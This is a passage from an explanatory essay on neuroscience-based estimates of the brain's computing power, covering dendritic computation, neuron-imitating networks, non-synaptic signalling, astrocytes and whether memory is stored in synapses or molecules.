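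The successful network was a temporal convolutional one, which passes a moving window of recent signals through a series of layers. This one had seven layers, each with 128 channels (filters working in parallel). It explained 94.6 per cent of the variance in the voltage and scored 0.991 for predicting spikes, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The cell still had its branching shape and its other ion channels, so the NMDA receptors were the main reason it was hard to imitate.

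Carlsmith calculates how much computation the large network requires. Each of the first layer's 128 channels combines 35 time steps of 1,278 inputs, so the layer takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million, multiply-and-add operations. In the other six layers, each of the 128 channels combines 35 time steps of 128 inputs. Together, these layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or about 3.4 million, operations. He rounds the total up to 10 million for each simulated millisecond. Counting each multiply-and-add as two FLOPs, the network requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and a brain of 10¹¹ such neurons would require 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

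The network imitated a simulated neuron, and nobody knows whether a real one would be harder or easier to imitate. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that there was no reliable way to measure how a neuron responds to a given pattern of inputs across its synapses. Another neuroscientist, Shaul Druckmann, doubted that even simulations as detailed as this one capture everything a neuron does. If they don't, the true figure could be higher. It could also be much lower, and Beniaguev and colleagues described their network as an upper bound, since a smaller one might do the same job.

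Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system usefully performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to forecast but couldn't be used to do a supercomputer's work. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects, and the electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body seem to carry out a logarithm, an addition and a multiplication. Predicting the neuron's voltage from moment to moment could require an elaborate model, but a programmer who wanted only its contribution to the escape could just write the formula.

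Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether a cortical neuron really has the abilities of a seven-layer network by training a living neuron on a task such a network can do, like classifying handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence that simple models leave out a lot of useful computation. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that the neuron would learn it.

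A useful imitation may not need to be accurate to the millisecond, either. Neuroscientists disagree about how much information lies in the timing of individual spikes and how much in their rate. Timing is precise in some systems, including the one barn owls use to locate sounds. Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman found that changing one spike out of millions in a simulated network completely reorganised its activity within half a second. But real brains keep working despite constant noise in the timing of their spikes, so much of the exact timing may be unimportant. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

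### A much smaller imitation

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues suggested in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) that the network had to be so large because it was badly suited to the job. A temporal convolutional network has no memory, so it has to recompute everything from a window of recent inputs, whereas a neuron retains information about past inputs in its voltage and chemistry. They designed a model with this kind of memory and trained it on the data from the same simulated cell.

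Each input spike to the model leaves a trace that fades over a few milliseconds. A small network with one hidden layer combines these traces with the values of about 20 memory units and calculates how those values should change. Each memory unit also fades at its own rate. One with a timescale of 25 milliseconds keeps about 96 per cent of its value each millisecond. A weighted sum of the memory values then gives the cell's voltage and its probability of firing.

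This model met the original accuracy standard for spikes with about 53,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), while the convolutional network had needed about 10 million. A second version, which first adds up neighbouring inputs on 45 artificial branches, needed only 8,104. With somewhat fewer inputs per branch and 15 memory units, 5,329 were enough. The shape of the tree mattered, because accuracy fell when the inputs on each artificial branch were no longer neighbours in the simulated cell. Within a branch, though, plain addition worked well. The model got significantly worse without the hidden layer or with fewer than about ten memory units.

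The parameter counts give a rough estimate of how much computation the model needs. It uses each parameter about once per simulated millisecond, in one multiplication and one addition, so 53,000 parameters come to about 1.1 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. The version with 8,104 parameters needs about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. Smaller operations, such as updating the fading traces, would less than double the second figure. The table compares these figures with those for two standard models without dendrites. Carlsmith takes the figures for the standard models from Izhikevich, and they exclude the computation for synapses.

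| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire (a simple point neuron) | 5,000 to 13,000 | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley (simulates channels in the membrane) | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Expressive Leaky Memory, with branches | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Expressive Leaky Memory, without branches | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Temporal convolutional network | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

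The networks in the last three rows all imitate the same simulated cell about equally well. One uses more than a thousand times as much computation as another, so the figure of 2 × 10²¹ reflected the choice of network much more than the properties of neurons. Somebody may yet find a network that needs even less computation.

Even the lowest of the three totals is above the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s that Carlsmith gets by counting spikes at synapses. Little of that gap is due to dendrites. Spieler and colleagues also trained a simple point neuron on the same data, updating it every millisecond in the same way. It had 1,280 parameters, about a quarter as many as their smallest accurate model, and it predicted spikes much less well, scoring 0.912. By this comparison, accounting for the dendrites takes about four times as much computation per neuron. Most of the remaining gap comes from recalculating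 everything a thousand times a second, whether or not any spikes have arrived.

The comparison is rough, partly because the trained point neuron tended to stay below its firing threshold, so a better-trained one might have come closer. Spieler and colleagues also warn that the size a model needs depends on what counts as a good enough fit. A real pyramidal cell has more than 1,278 inputs, so all these models would need more computation to represent one.

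### Human and rodent neurons

The cell in these experiments came from a rat, and human neurons appear to be more complex. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2018) proposed measuring a neuron's complexity by the largest number of NMDA spikes it can produce at once without the spikes interfering with each other, since each spike marks a part of the dendritic tree that can process its inputs separately. Shapira and colleagues report about 25 for a model of a human pyramidal cell from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, and 14 for the rat equivalent. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (2026), a review, reports that these human cells have an average of 11.6 millimetres of dendrite, compared with 5.5 in rodents.

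The larger dendritic tree also seems to affect speed. It makes the voltage at the cell body change faster, so human neurons can follow inputs that vary up to 400 to 600 times a second, compared with 100 to 200 for the rat cells.

Segev's group has also used its imitation method to compare how complex different neurons are. No standard measure existed, according to their preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*. In the published study, Aizenbud and colleagues (2026) used detailed models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons. They trained the same kind of artificial network on each, as PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* describes, and the worse the network's predictions were, the higher the cell scored on their Functional Complexity Index. In an earlier comparison by the group, which Shapira and colleagues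 review, networks of every depth tested imitated the human cell less accurately than the rat cell.

These results make it more plausible that part of what distinguishes human brains lies inside the cells, but they don't imply a large increase in the computation needed. If that computation grows in proportion to the number of independent compartments or the length of dendrite, a human neuron needs about twice as much as a rat neuron. A score on the index can't be converted into FLOP/s, because it measures how badly a given network did, not how much larger a network would have to be to do well. The work on the layer 5 cell suggests that a poor score might also mean the network was the wrong kind.

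The Hebrew University of Jerusalem press release *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* suggests that the study may inspire AI systems made of more powerful artificial neurons. Such neurons might make AI systems more efficient, but they aren't needed to match what a complex neuron does, since the networks in these experiments imitate one by combining many simple units.

### The tree argument

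The tree structure of dendrites is also a general reason to expect them to add only a modest amount of computation. Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith's investigation and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that much dendritic processing amounts to adding up a group of inputs and applying a nonlinear rule (one whose output is not proportional to its input) to the sum. Since the branches form a tree, with each input on one branch, there can't be more of these groups than there are inputs.

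Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, assuming that an addition takes 1 FLOP and applying a nonlinear rule takes 10. A point neuron needs 1,000 FLOPs to add its inputs and 10 to apply its rule, or 1,010 in total. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendritic subunits, each subunit needs 110 FLOPs to add its 100 inputs and apply a rule, so the ten need 1,100. The cell body needs another 20 to add the ten results and apply its own rule. The total is then 1,120 FLOPs, 11 per cent more than for the point neuron. In the extreme case, where every input has its own subunit, the total is 12,010, about twelve times as many as for the point neuron.

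The argument fails if the point neuron can skip silent inputs. If each of the 1,000 inputs carries an average of one spike per second, only about one spike arrives each millisecond, and a point neuron needs 1 FLOP to add it and 10 to decide whether to fire. If the neuron instead has 100 subunits, all recalculated every millisecond, their rules take 1,000 FLOPs. Combining their results takes another 100, and adding the original 11 brings the total to 1,111, about a hundred times as much. Dendrites could therefore raise an estimate based on spikes at synapses well above its original range.

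A program might avoid most of this extra work by updating a subunit only when a spike reaches it. In the example, that would take about 22 FLOPs per millisecond, twice as many as the point neuron. But this is harder if a branch keeps changing by itself, as it does during an NMDA spike. The program would then have to keep updating the branch or have a shortcut for calculating how its voltage will change. Dendritic spikes that spread between branches also weaken the argument, because the branches are then no longer separate. The shape of the tree still limits how they interact, though. Most of the experts who discussed the argument with Carlsmith were sympathetic to it, but Druckmann was not convinced.

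Several experts also expected a neuron's computation to be simple because a neuron doesn't receive or send much information. On one rough estimate it takes in 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second, and Carlsmith supposes an output of about 10. But a small amount of information can require a lot of computation. Finding the prime factors of RSA-240, a number only about 800 bits long, took about 900 years of processor time. Nobody thinks that neurons factorise large numbers, but the small amount of information doesn't by itself rule out other demanding calculations. Carlsmith regards dendrites as probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine whether a neuron fires, though on balance he doubts that they increase it substantially.

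### Dettmers's estimate and Byrnes's reply

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers reached almost the same total by a different route several years before Beniaguev and colleagues released their work. In a 2015 blog post, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, he argued that a single neuron is like an entire convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image and often keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. Dettmers thought dendritic spikes do something similar, because a spike on one branch amplifies the signals on the branches around it. He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10²¹ FLOP/s and concluded that a technological singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. He has since made a separate case based on the physical limits of chips.

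His calculation was:

86 billion × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹

The first two numbers are the neurons in the brain and the updates per second. The first bracket represents a neuron's inputs from 10,000 synapses over five time steps. The second represents the filter, with 250 (5 × 50) dendritic branches over five time steps. He multiplied the brackets because convolution applies the whole filter at every position in the input.

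The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, objected that this formula counts calculations no neuron would need. It pairs every synapse with every branch, including branches on the far side of the cell. Byrnes argued that a synapse affects a distant branch, if at all, through the combined state of its own dendrite. A simulation could therefore calculate the effect of each synapse and then combine the results branch by branch, so the number of synapses should be added to the number of branches, not multiplied by it. That replaces 2.5 million pairs with 10,250 calculations, about 240 times fewer.

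The formula also pairs each of the last five time steps at a synapse with each of the last five at a branch, which multiplies the computation by 25. Byrnes would instead have the simulation store the neuron's current state and update it at each step, as the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron does. Finally, he divided by ten because most synapses are inactive most of the time. Together, the three reductions lower the estimate by a factor of about 60,000, close to his own rough figure of 50,000. He asked readers not to divide Dettmers's total by that figure and call the result his estimate, since he was only criticising Dettmers's number. He deferred to Carlsmith's report for a better one. In December 2025 he added that he no longer endorsed many details in the first part of his post, but was more confident than ever in this criticism.

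Spieler and colleagues' results support Byrnes, since their model keeps a running state and combines inputs by branch, yet is accurate and needs little computation. Another weakness of Dettmers's formula is that it treats all neurons alike. By his own count, 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, with about four dendrites and 15 inputs each. The totals in the table have the same weakness, because they multiply the computation needed to model a large cortical cell by 10¹¹. Shapira and colleagues put the number of neurons in the human cortex at about 16 billion.

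Dettmers called his total a lower bound because it left out much of the biology, including the neuron's proteins and genes and the glial cells around it. Those might well increase the computation needed to simulate a brain. But a commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that to show human-level AI is out of reach, Dettmers would need the minimum computation required by any method, including those that don't simulate a brain.

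Dettmers anticipated this objection. He argued that brains use so much energy that evolution must have optimised them heavily, and that it is naive to expect engineers to do better when they don't even know how the brain learns. This is a reason to doubt that the brain wastes much energy. But evolution reduced energy use in living tissue, and the method that uses the least energy there isn't necessarily the one that needs the fewest operations on a chip.

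## Brain signals that do not pass through chemical synapses

The artificial networks that imitate single neurons take all their input from chemical synapses. Real brain cells also influence each other by releasing chemicals that drift between cells, by passing electric current directly to their neighbours and by producing weak electric fields. Cells other than neurons also take part in this signalling. A map of chemical synapses omits these signals, so a simulation built from such a map could be inaccurate even with a perfect model of every neuron.

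The missing signals might take little computation to reproduce, even if they have large effects. A radio's volume control, for example, affects everything the listener hears, but including it in a simulation of the radio adds only one multiplication per sample of sound.

Carlsmith's estimate for synapses is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, assuming 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spike per second at each, and 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike. He guesses that other signals would not add substantially to this, because each kind is slower, less precisely aimed, less common or less clearly relevant to the brain's tasks than signalling at synapses.

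### Neuropeptides and other neuromodulators

Neuromodulators include dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and many neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids such as oxytocin. A neurotransmitter crosses a synaptic gap of about 20 nanometres, but a neuropeptide can reach receptors hundreds of micrometres away, some ten thousand times as far, and can last for minutes. Nearly all neuropeptides act on receptors that start chemical reactions inside the cell instead of opening an ion channel directly. The effects begin slowly and last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes.

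Neuromodulators change how readily neurons fire and how strongly synapses act. In the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls a crab's stomach, neuromodulators strengthen some connections or select among them, so the same set of connections can work as several circuits. Carlsmith thinks there is strong evidence that these chemicals affect animals' behavior.

Neurons release neuropeptides sparingly. Leng and Ludwig, whom Carlsmith cites, estimated in 2008 that a nerve ending in the pituitary gland may need about 400 spikes to release one vesicle (packet) of peptide. They also estimated that an oxytocin cell releases one vesicle every few seconds. They described peptides as "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another.

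The most thorough test of what a wiring map leaves out was done in the roundworm *C. elegans*. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms so that a pulse of light could activate a single neuron while a microscope tracked calcium, a sign of activity, in the rest of the head. They held 113 worms still and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the head. Activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other in 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent.

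To see what the wiring alone would predict, the researchers modeled how signals would travel along every path in the connectome. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome and used gene activity to infer whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs of neurons with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but overall the predicted sizes were less accurate than using the average response for every pair. When the researchers used a computer to find the best strength and sign for each existing connection, the fit improved but was still poor.

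Chemicals released outside synapses explain part of the mismatch. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms without UNC-31, a protein that neurons need to release peptides and several other neuromodulators. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs responded in the mutants, and their responses matched the wiring better, though still poorly. Much of the mismatch must therefore have other causes, such as mistaken assumptions in the model or connections that vary with the animal's state.

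The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that three other neuron types, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in worms that could release peptides, and weakly or not at all in the mutants. A search through all the pairs found 53 that were connected in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, so they may communicate entirely outside synapses. These are 4 per cent of the connected pairs, but the share that communicates outside synapses is probably higher, because the search would miss pairs that also communicate through synapses. Signals within these 53 pairs travelled about as fast as signals within other pairs, and some peptide-dependent responses took less than a second.

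This weakens the argument that peptide signals are slow and imprecise, at least for worms. A peptide can act quickly, and it affects only neurons that have a receptor for it. But the time a molecule takes to diffuse grows with the square of the distance, so a signal travelling ten times as far takes a hundred times as long. Randi and colleagues suggest that diffusing peptides may be uniquely well suited to the worm's small size. Their experiment measured neural activity, not behaviour, in immobilised worms. These worms carried extra genes that slowed their crawling, when free, to 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms.

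Other researchers have mapped the worm's chemical signals by matching neurons that make a chemical with neurons that have a receptor for it. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) reports that the network for monoamines, the group that includes dopamine and serotonin, is star-shaped, with a few hubs that broadcast to many other neurons. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues, 2023) combines data on anatomy and gene activity with biochemical tests of which peptides activate which receptors. The resulting draft network is dense and decentralised, and several of its hubs are little-studied neurons. Maps like these show which neurons could exchange a chemical, but not whether they do, or with what effect. Randi's experiment gives them some support, since most of the 53 pairs have a matching peptide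 and receptor.

### Gases, gap junctions and electric fields

Neurons also make the gases nitric oxide and carbon monoxide, and fatty molecules called endocannabinoids. All of these pass through cell membranes, so they can spread to nearby cells without a synapse. They travel by diffusion, which limits their speed and makes them hard to direct at particular cells. Nelson and colleagues reported in 1995 that male mice without the enzyme that neurons use to make nitric oxide were abnormally aggressive. However, the mice had lacked the enzyme all their lives, so their brains may have developed differently.

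Gap junctions are channels that join two cells and let charged atoms flow between them. They pass a signal in a fraction of a millisecond, often in both directions, and they transmit small changes in voltage as well as spikes. Worms with defects in the gap-junction genes *unc-7* and *unc-9* move in an uncoordinated way. In the mouse retina, Trenholm and colleagues (2013) found a network of neurons, coupled by gap junctions, that registers the leading edge of a moving object at nearly the same place whatever the object's speed.

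Gap junctions are faster than chemical synapses and connect specific cells, so Carlsmith can't dismiss them as slow or imprecise. He discounts them because they are less common and because experts treat them as less important. But their rarity might not make them negligible. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith told him that a gap junction can be modelled as a connection that updates at every time step, not just when a spike arrives. With millisecond steps, that means a thousand updates per second, compared with about one for a typical chemical synapse. A brain with one gap junction for every thousand chemical synapses would therefore need about as many updates for its gap junctions as for its chemical synapses. If each update took the same amount of computation, this would only double the total. Another neuroscientist, Barak Pearlmutter, expected gap junctions to be easy to model because they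 respond roughly in proportion to the voltage across them.

Active neurons also affect other neurons through the electric fields they produce. Neuroscientists call these ephaptic effects. Chiang and colleagues (2019) showed that a slow wave of activity could cross between two separated pieces of hippocampus, where neither synapses nor gap junctions could have carried it. The wave stopped when they cancelled the field. In experiments by Anastassiou and colleagues (2011), fields changed a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt. A resting neuron typically needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire, but these smaller changes could still affect when neurons fire.

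It is unclear whether such electric fields do anything useful in a healthy mammalian brain, where constant noise from synaptic input may mask their effects. In flies, though, Su and colleagues (2012) found that smell-sensing neurons packed into the same hair inhibit each other without synapses, probably through their electric fields, and that this can alter how a fly responds to an odour. A simulation might need only one value per neighbourhood to represent a field that many cells produce together. If the field's exact shape mattered, though, the simulation would have to divide the space around the cells into small elements and calculate the field in each, which could take a lot of computation.

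### Astrocytes

Astrocytes are star-shaped glial cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses. One astrocyte can contact more than a million synapses. When it detects neurotransmitters released there, its internal calcium rises, and it can release chemicals that change how the synapses work. Some of these calcium responses begin about 120 milliseconds after the neurons are active, while others take seconds.

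The clearest evidence that glia affect behaviour comes from young zebrafish. A zebrafish swims to hold its position when its surroundings seem to drift. Experimenters can fix one in gel with its tail free and project moving stripes beneath it. Normally they make the stripes respond to its tail movements, as though it were swimming forward. If they switch this feedback off, its tail movements no longer affect the stripes, and it eventually stops trying to swim.

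Mu and colleagues (2019) found that neurons containing noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine) respond to the failed attempts and raise calcium levels in radial astroglia, cells similar to the astrocytes of mammals. The calcium accumulates as the failures continue, and the glia then suppress swimming. They supported this account by destroying or artificially activating the relevant cells. *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, a 2025 paper in *Science*, describes the next step. The glia release ATP, which turns into adenosine outside the cell. The adenosine then acts on neurons that stop the fish from swimming. In the same issue, Lefton and colleagues reported that noradrenaline also weakens synapses in the mouse hippocampus by acting on astrocytes rather than on neurons.

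So glia are part of how a fish decides to give up. A program could make this decision with only a few operations per attempt, by keeping a running total of failures and giving up when the total passed a threshold.

Carlsmith gives two reasons to expect glia to add little computation. First, glial cells are about as numerous as neurons, and only 20 to 40 per cent of them are astrocytes, so even if an astrocyte took as much computation to simulate as a neuron, including astrocytes would less than double the total. Second, glia use little energy. One estimate is that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much as a neuron. If glia did most of the brain's information processing, it would be odd for neurons to use most of the energy.

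Neither reason is conclusive. An astrocyte contacts far more synapses than a typical neuron has, so the two cells may not be comparable units. Energy use is also an uncertain guide because, as Carlsmith admits, a process that uses very little energy can take a lot of computation to model. His argument is better evidence of what glia probably do than of the most they could do.

### The cost of simulating slow chemicals

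A rough calculation shows how much would have to be going on for these signals to change the hardware estimate. Suppose that each of 10¹¹ neurons needs 100 extra variables, for the concentrations of chemicals around it and the reactions they have set off inside it. A program updates each variable ten times a second, using 10 FLOPs each time:

10¹¹ neurons × 100 variables × 10 updates per second × 10 FLOPs = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

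This is in the middle of Carlsmith's synaptic range, 100 times the bottom and one hundredth of the top. Adding it would double his estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for matching the whole brain's performance, a modest change given that the estimate could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction.

The assumptions are generous in some ways. Neighbouring neurons share much of the same chemical environment, so a program could calculate many concentrations once for a whole region. Processes that unfold over seconds or minutes might need only one update per second, which would reduce the total to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But updating every variable each millisecond would raise it to 10¹⁷, the top of the synaptic range. Giving 100 variables to every synapse as well as every neuron would raise it to between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹, even at ten updates per second. Carlsmith's points about speed and spatial precision are reasons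 to think that neither change is necessary.

His point about frequency is less useful, because the number of releases puts no firm limit on the computation. On his figures, the average neuron receives between 100 and 10,000 spikes per second through its synapses. If each spike took 1 FLOP to simulate and the neuron released one peptide vesicle every three seconds, each release would have to take between 300 and 30,000 FLOPs for peptides to need as much computation as synapses. That is a lot of computation for one release, but a release can start reactions that continue for minutes, and a program may have to keep calculating them long after the vesicle has emptied.

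The neuroscientist Eve Marder raised a more general problem in a discussion with Carlsmith that concentrated on the stomatogastric ganglion. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020) summarises it. She told him that in a real nervous system, processes that take milliseconds interact with others that take much longer, up to years, and that neuroscientists separate the fast from the slow partly because of the limits of their experiments and computers. Carlsmith accepts that a simulation might need far more computation if it had to update all the relevant variables as often as the fastest ones.

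A program doesn't have to update slow variables every millisecond just because they interact with fast activity. A chemical concentration that takes a minute to change is almost constant over a millisecond, so the program can hold it fixed while it simulates the fast activity, then adjust it to reflect what happened. If all 100 variables in a neuron affected each other, each update would involve calculating 10,000 influences. At 2 FLOPs each and ten updates per second, that comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain, still within the synaptic range. If the variables also needed updating every millisecond, the total would be 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

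Marder's point is more worrying if a circuit is close to a tipping point, where a small error in a slow variable could switch it into a different pattern of activity. It is also a reason not to assume that a process is slow before anyone has measured it, as the worm's fast peptide signals show.

### A model in which astrocytes store memories

*Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2023) proposes a much larger role for glia. It models an associative memory, which recovers a complete pattern from a damaged version, such as a picture with pieces missing. The classic model of this kind, the Hopfield network, stores patterns in the strengths of the connections between pairs of neurons. The number of patterns it can hold is roughly proportional to the number of neurons.

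In the new model, a branch of a single astrocyte surrounds each synapse. Activity at the synapse raises the calcium in that branch, and the calcium moves to other branches, which then alter their own synapses. The rates at which calcium moves between branches store the memories. Since each branch belongs to a synapse between two neurons, a link between two branches connects the activity of up to four neurons. The network can therefore store about N³ patterns. It has N neurons, N² synapses and N² branches, so when N is large the number of parts grows in proportion to N², and the number of patterns per part grows in proportion to N. An earlier design by Krotov and Hopfield used additional neurons in place of the astrocyte, and its number of patterns per part stayed constant as the network grew.

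The gain disappears if the links between branches are counted as parts. To store N³ patterns, each of the N² branches needs an adjustable link to every other, which makes N⁴ links. Each pattern contains N bits, so N³ patterns contain N⁴ bits, or one bit per link. A Hopfield network also stores one bit per connection, with N patterns of N bits in N² connections, so the astrocyte's extra capacity comes from having more places to store information.

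Fully connecting the branches of an astrocyte that contacts a million synapses would take a trillion links inside one cell, each with its own setting. A cell probably could not maintain so many. Kozachkov and colleagues leave it to future experiments to determine how detailed the communication is, but they calculate that capacity is proportional to the number of links per branch. If that number stays constant as the network grows, the network stores about as many patterns as a Hopfield network.

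Their proof that the network settles on a stored memory also requires the links to be symmetrical, which real ones may not be. In a simulation that met this condition, the network stored 25 small pictures and recalled the four they tested. They also trained a version without the symmetry to restore images with about 40 per cent of the pixels hidden. These results show that such a network can work on a computer. To test whether brains use one, they suggest interfering with the movement of calcium inside astrocytes, which should significantly impair recall if they are right.

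If each of the brain's roughly 20 billion astrocytes used all 10¹² of its possible links, there would be 2 × 10²² links. Updating each one ten times a second at 2 FLOPs per update would take 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, millions of times the top of Carlsmith's synaptic range. But this figure takes the model's least supported assumption to its limit, and a program could often avoid simulating the links. The same equations can be written so that the program compares the network's current state with each stored pattern, and the amount of computation then depends on the number of patterns.

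Existing AI may already do something similar. The neuron-astrocyte model belongs to a family of networks related to attention, the operation a transformer (the usual design for a language model) uses to combine information from different parts of its input. When all the links have the same value, the network settles into states that approximate the output of a transformer's attention. If astrocytes do work this way, a machine might reproduce their contribution without anything that resembles an astrocyte.

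### Information missing from a connectome

Even where these signals add little computation, modeling them can require a lot of information that a connectome doesn't contain. For example, the worm's sensory neuron AFD can inhibit another neuron, AIY, by releasing the neurotransmitter glutamate. But AFD also releases peptides that make its overall effect on AIY excitatory, so someone who knew only about the glutamate connection would wrongly expect inhibition. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, an analysis of the worm's chemical synapses and gap junctions, says that knowing the wiring is likely necessary to understand a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

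Chemical signalling can also change while the neurons remain recognisably the same. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* compares related worms whose neurons correspond to each other. Which neurons make which peptides varies significantly between species, and which neurons have which peptide receptors varies even more. The ASK neuron, for instance, activates the peptide gene *nlp-3* in *C. elegans* but not in the other species compared. Knowing which neurons a worm has is therefore not enough to work out all the messages they exchange.

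For a human brain, 100 additional settings per neuron would come to 10¹³ numbers, between 1 and 10 per cent as many as the synaptic weights, so a computer that could store the weights could store these too. Measuring them would be the hard part, because an image of the wiring does not show which receptors a cell has or how strongly it responds to a peptide. Emulating a particular brain would require these measurements, but training an AI system from data would not.

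## Whether memory is stored in synapses or inside cells

An emulation of a particular person's brain would have to include what that person had learned, so its builders would need to know where the brain stores memories. On the standard view, lasting memories are stored as changes in which neurons connect and how strongly. A minority of researchers think molecules inside cells store at least some of them. If they are right, even a perfect map of the synapses would miss those memories.

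### The synaptic theory

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly makes the other fire. Experimenters later found that many synapses behave roughly this way. *A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism* (Johansson, 2015) gives a simple version of this rule. If neurons A and B repeatedly excite neuron D at nearly the same time, their synapses onto D become stronger (long-term potentiation). If A and B fire at unrelated times, or A excites D only weakly and rarely, the synapses become weaker (long-term depression). Both are forms of synaptic plasticity.

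An experience activates a particular group of neurons. If the synapses between them strengthen, anything that later activates part of the group will tend to activate the rest, so a smell can bring back the memory of a whole room. Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram, and the neurons that take part in it engram cells.

Long-term memories survive operations in which surgeons cool the brain until its electrical activity stops, so they can't depend on continuous firing. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie) cites these operations as evidence that the brain stores memories in some stable structure. More specific evidence comes from optogenetics, a method that uses light to control genetically altered cells. In 2012 Liu and colleagues marked the neurons in the mouse hippocampus that were active while a mouse learned to fear a place.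 Shining light on those neurons later made the mouse recall its fear. In 2015 Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues marked the dendritic spines (small bumps that carry synapses) that had grown while mice learned a motor task. When they used light to shrink those spines, the mice lost much of the skill.

The experiment with spines is good evidence that the skill depended on particular synapses. It doesn't show whether those synapses held everything the mice had learned or were only needed to use it.

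The theory also has to explain how a synapse can stay strong for decades when its proteins break down much sooner. PsyPost's *Scientists discover glue that holds memory together in fascinating neuroscience breakthrough* describes a possible answer. A protein called KIBRA attaches to the synapses active during learning and keeps an enzyme, PKMζ, there. The enzyme strengthens the synapse, and the pairing of KIBRA and PKMζ persists as new molecules replace old ones.

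### The case for molecules inside the cell

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel argues that synapses are unsuited to storing facts. Animals remember quantities, such as the interval between a tone and a puff of air, and use them to decide what to do, so the brain must store numbers in a form it can retrieve. A synaptic weight depends on the interval, but also on how many times the tone and the puff occurred together and how far apart the trials were, so the brain could not recover the interval from the weight alone. Gallistel and Adam King also pointed out that a synapse takes two neurons and a great many molecules to build. They expected the basic unit of memory to be a molecule or part of one.

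*The Synaptic Theory of Memory*, a defence of the standard view, answers that synapses are better memory devices because they join two neurons, since associative memories link groups of neurons. This is a good reply for memories like the name that goes with a face, but it doesn't explain how the brain stores a number. However, a network can store a time interval if some of its neurons respond later than others to the same signal, and learning strengthens the synapses of those that respond at the right moment.

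In 2023, the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman proposed a compromise in which molecules inside cells store the brain's model of how the world works, and synapses store what the brain needs to draw quick conclusions from that model. The brain would then need both kinds of storage.

*Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, a review, credits the molecular theory with separating a stable store from the synaptic changes that may be needed only to write to it, but says its mechanism still lacks substantial validation. A cell would need some way to write an experience into a molecule, find it again and turn it back into electrical activity.

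### A time interval learned by one neuron

The best evidence for Gallistel's kind of memory comes from experiments on blinking. If an experimenter repeatedly plays a tone and then blows air at an animal's eye after a fixed delay, the animal learns to blink just before the puff. Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellum's cortex, control this blink. They normally fire all the time, which inhibits the neurons they connect to. After training, they pause at the right moment, and the pause triggers the blink.

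The usual explanation is that the timing comes from the network that supplies the Purkinje cell's input. Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues tested this in ferrets by bypassing most of that network (*Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, 2014). They replaced the tone with stimulation of the parallel fibres, which connect directly to the Purkinje cell, and the puff of air with stimulation of the climbing fibre, which normally carries the signal from the puff. The input therefore contained no changing pattern that could indicate how much time had passed.

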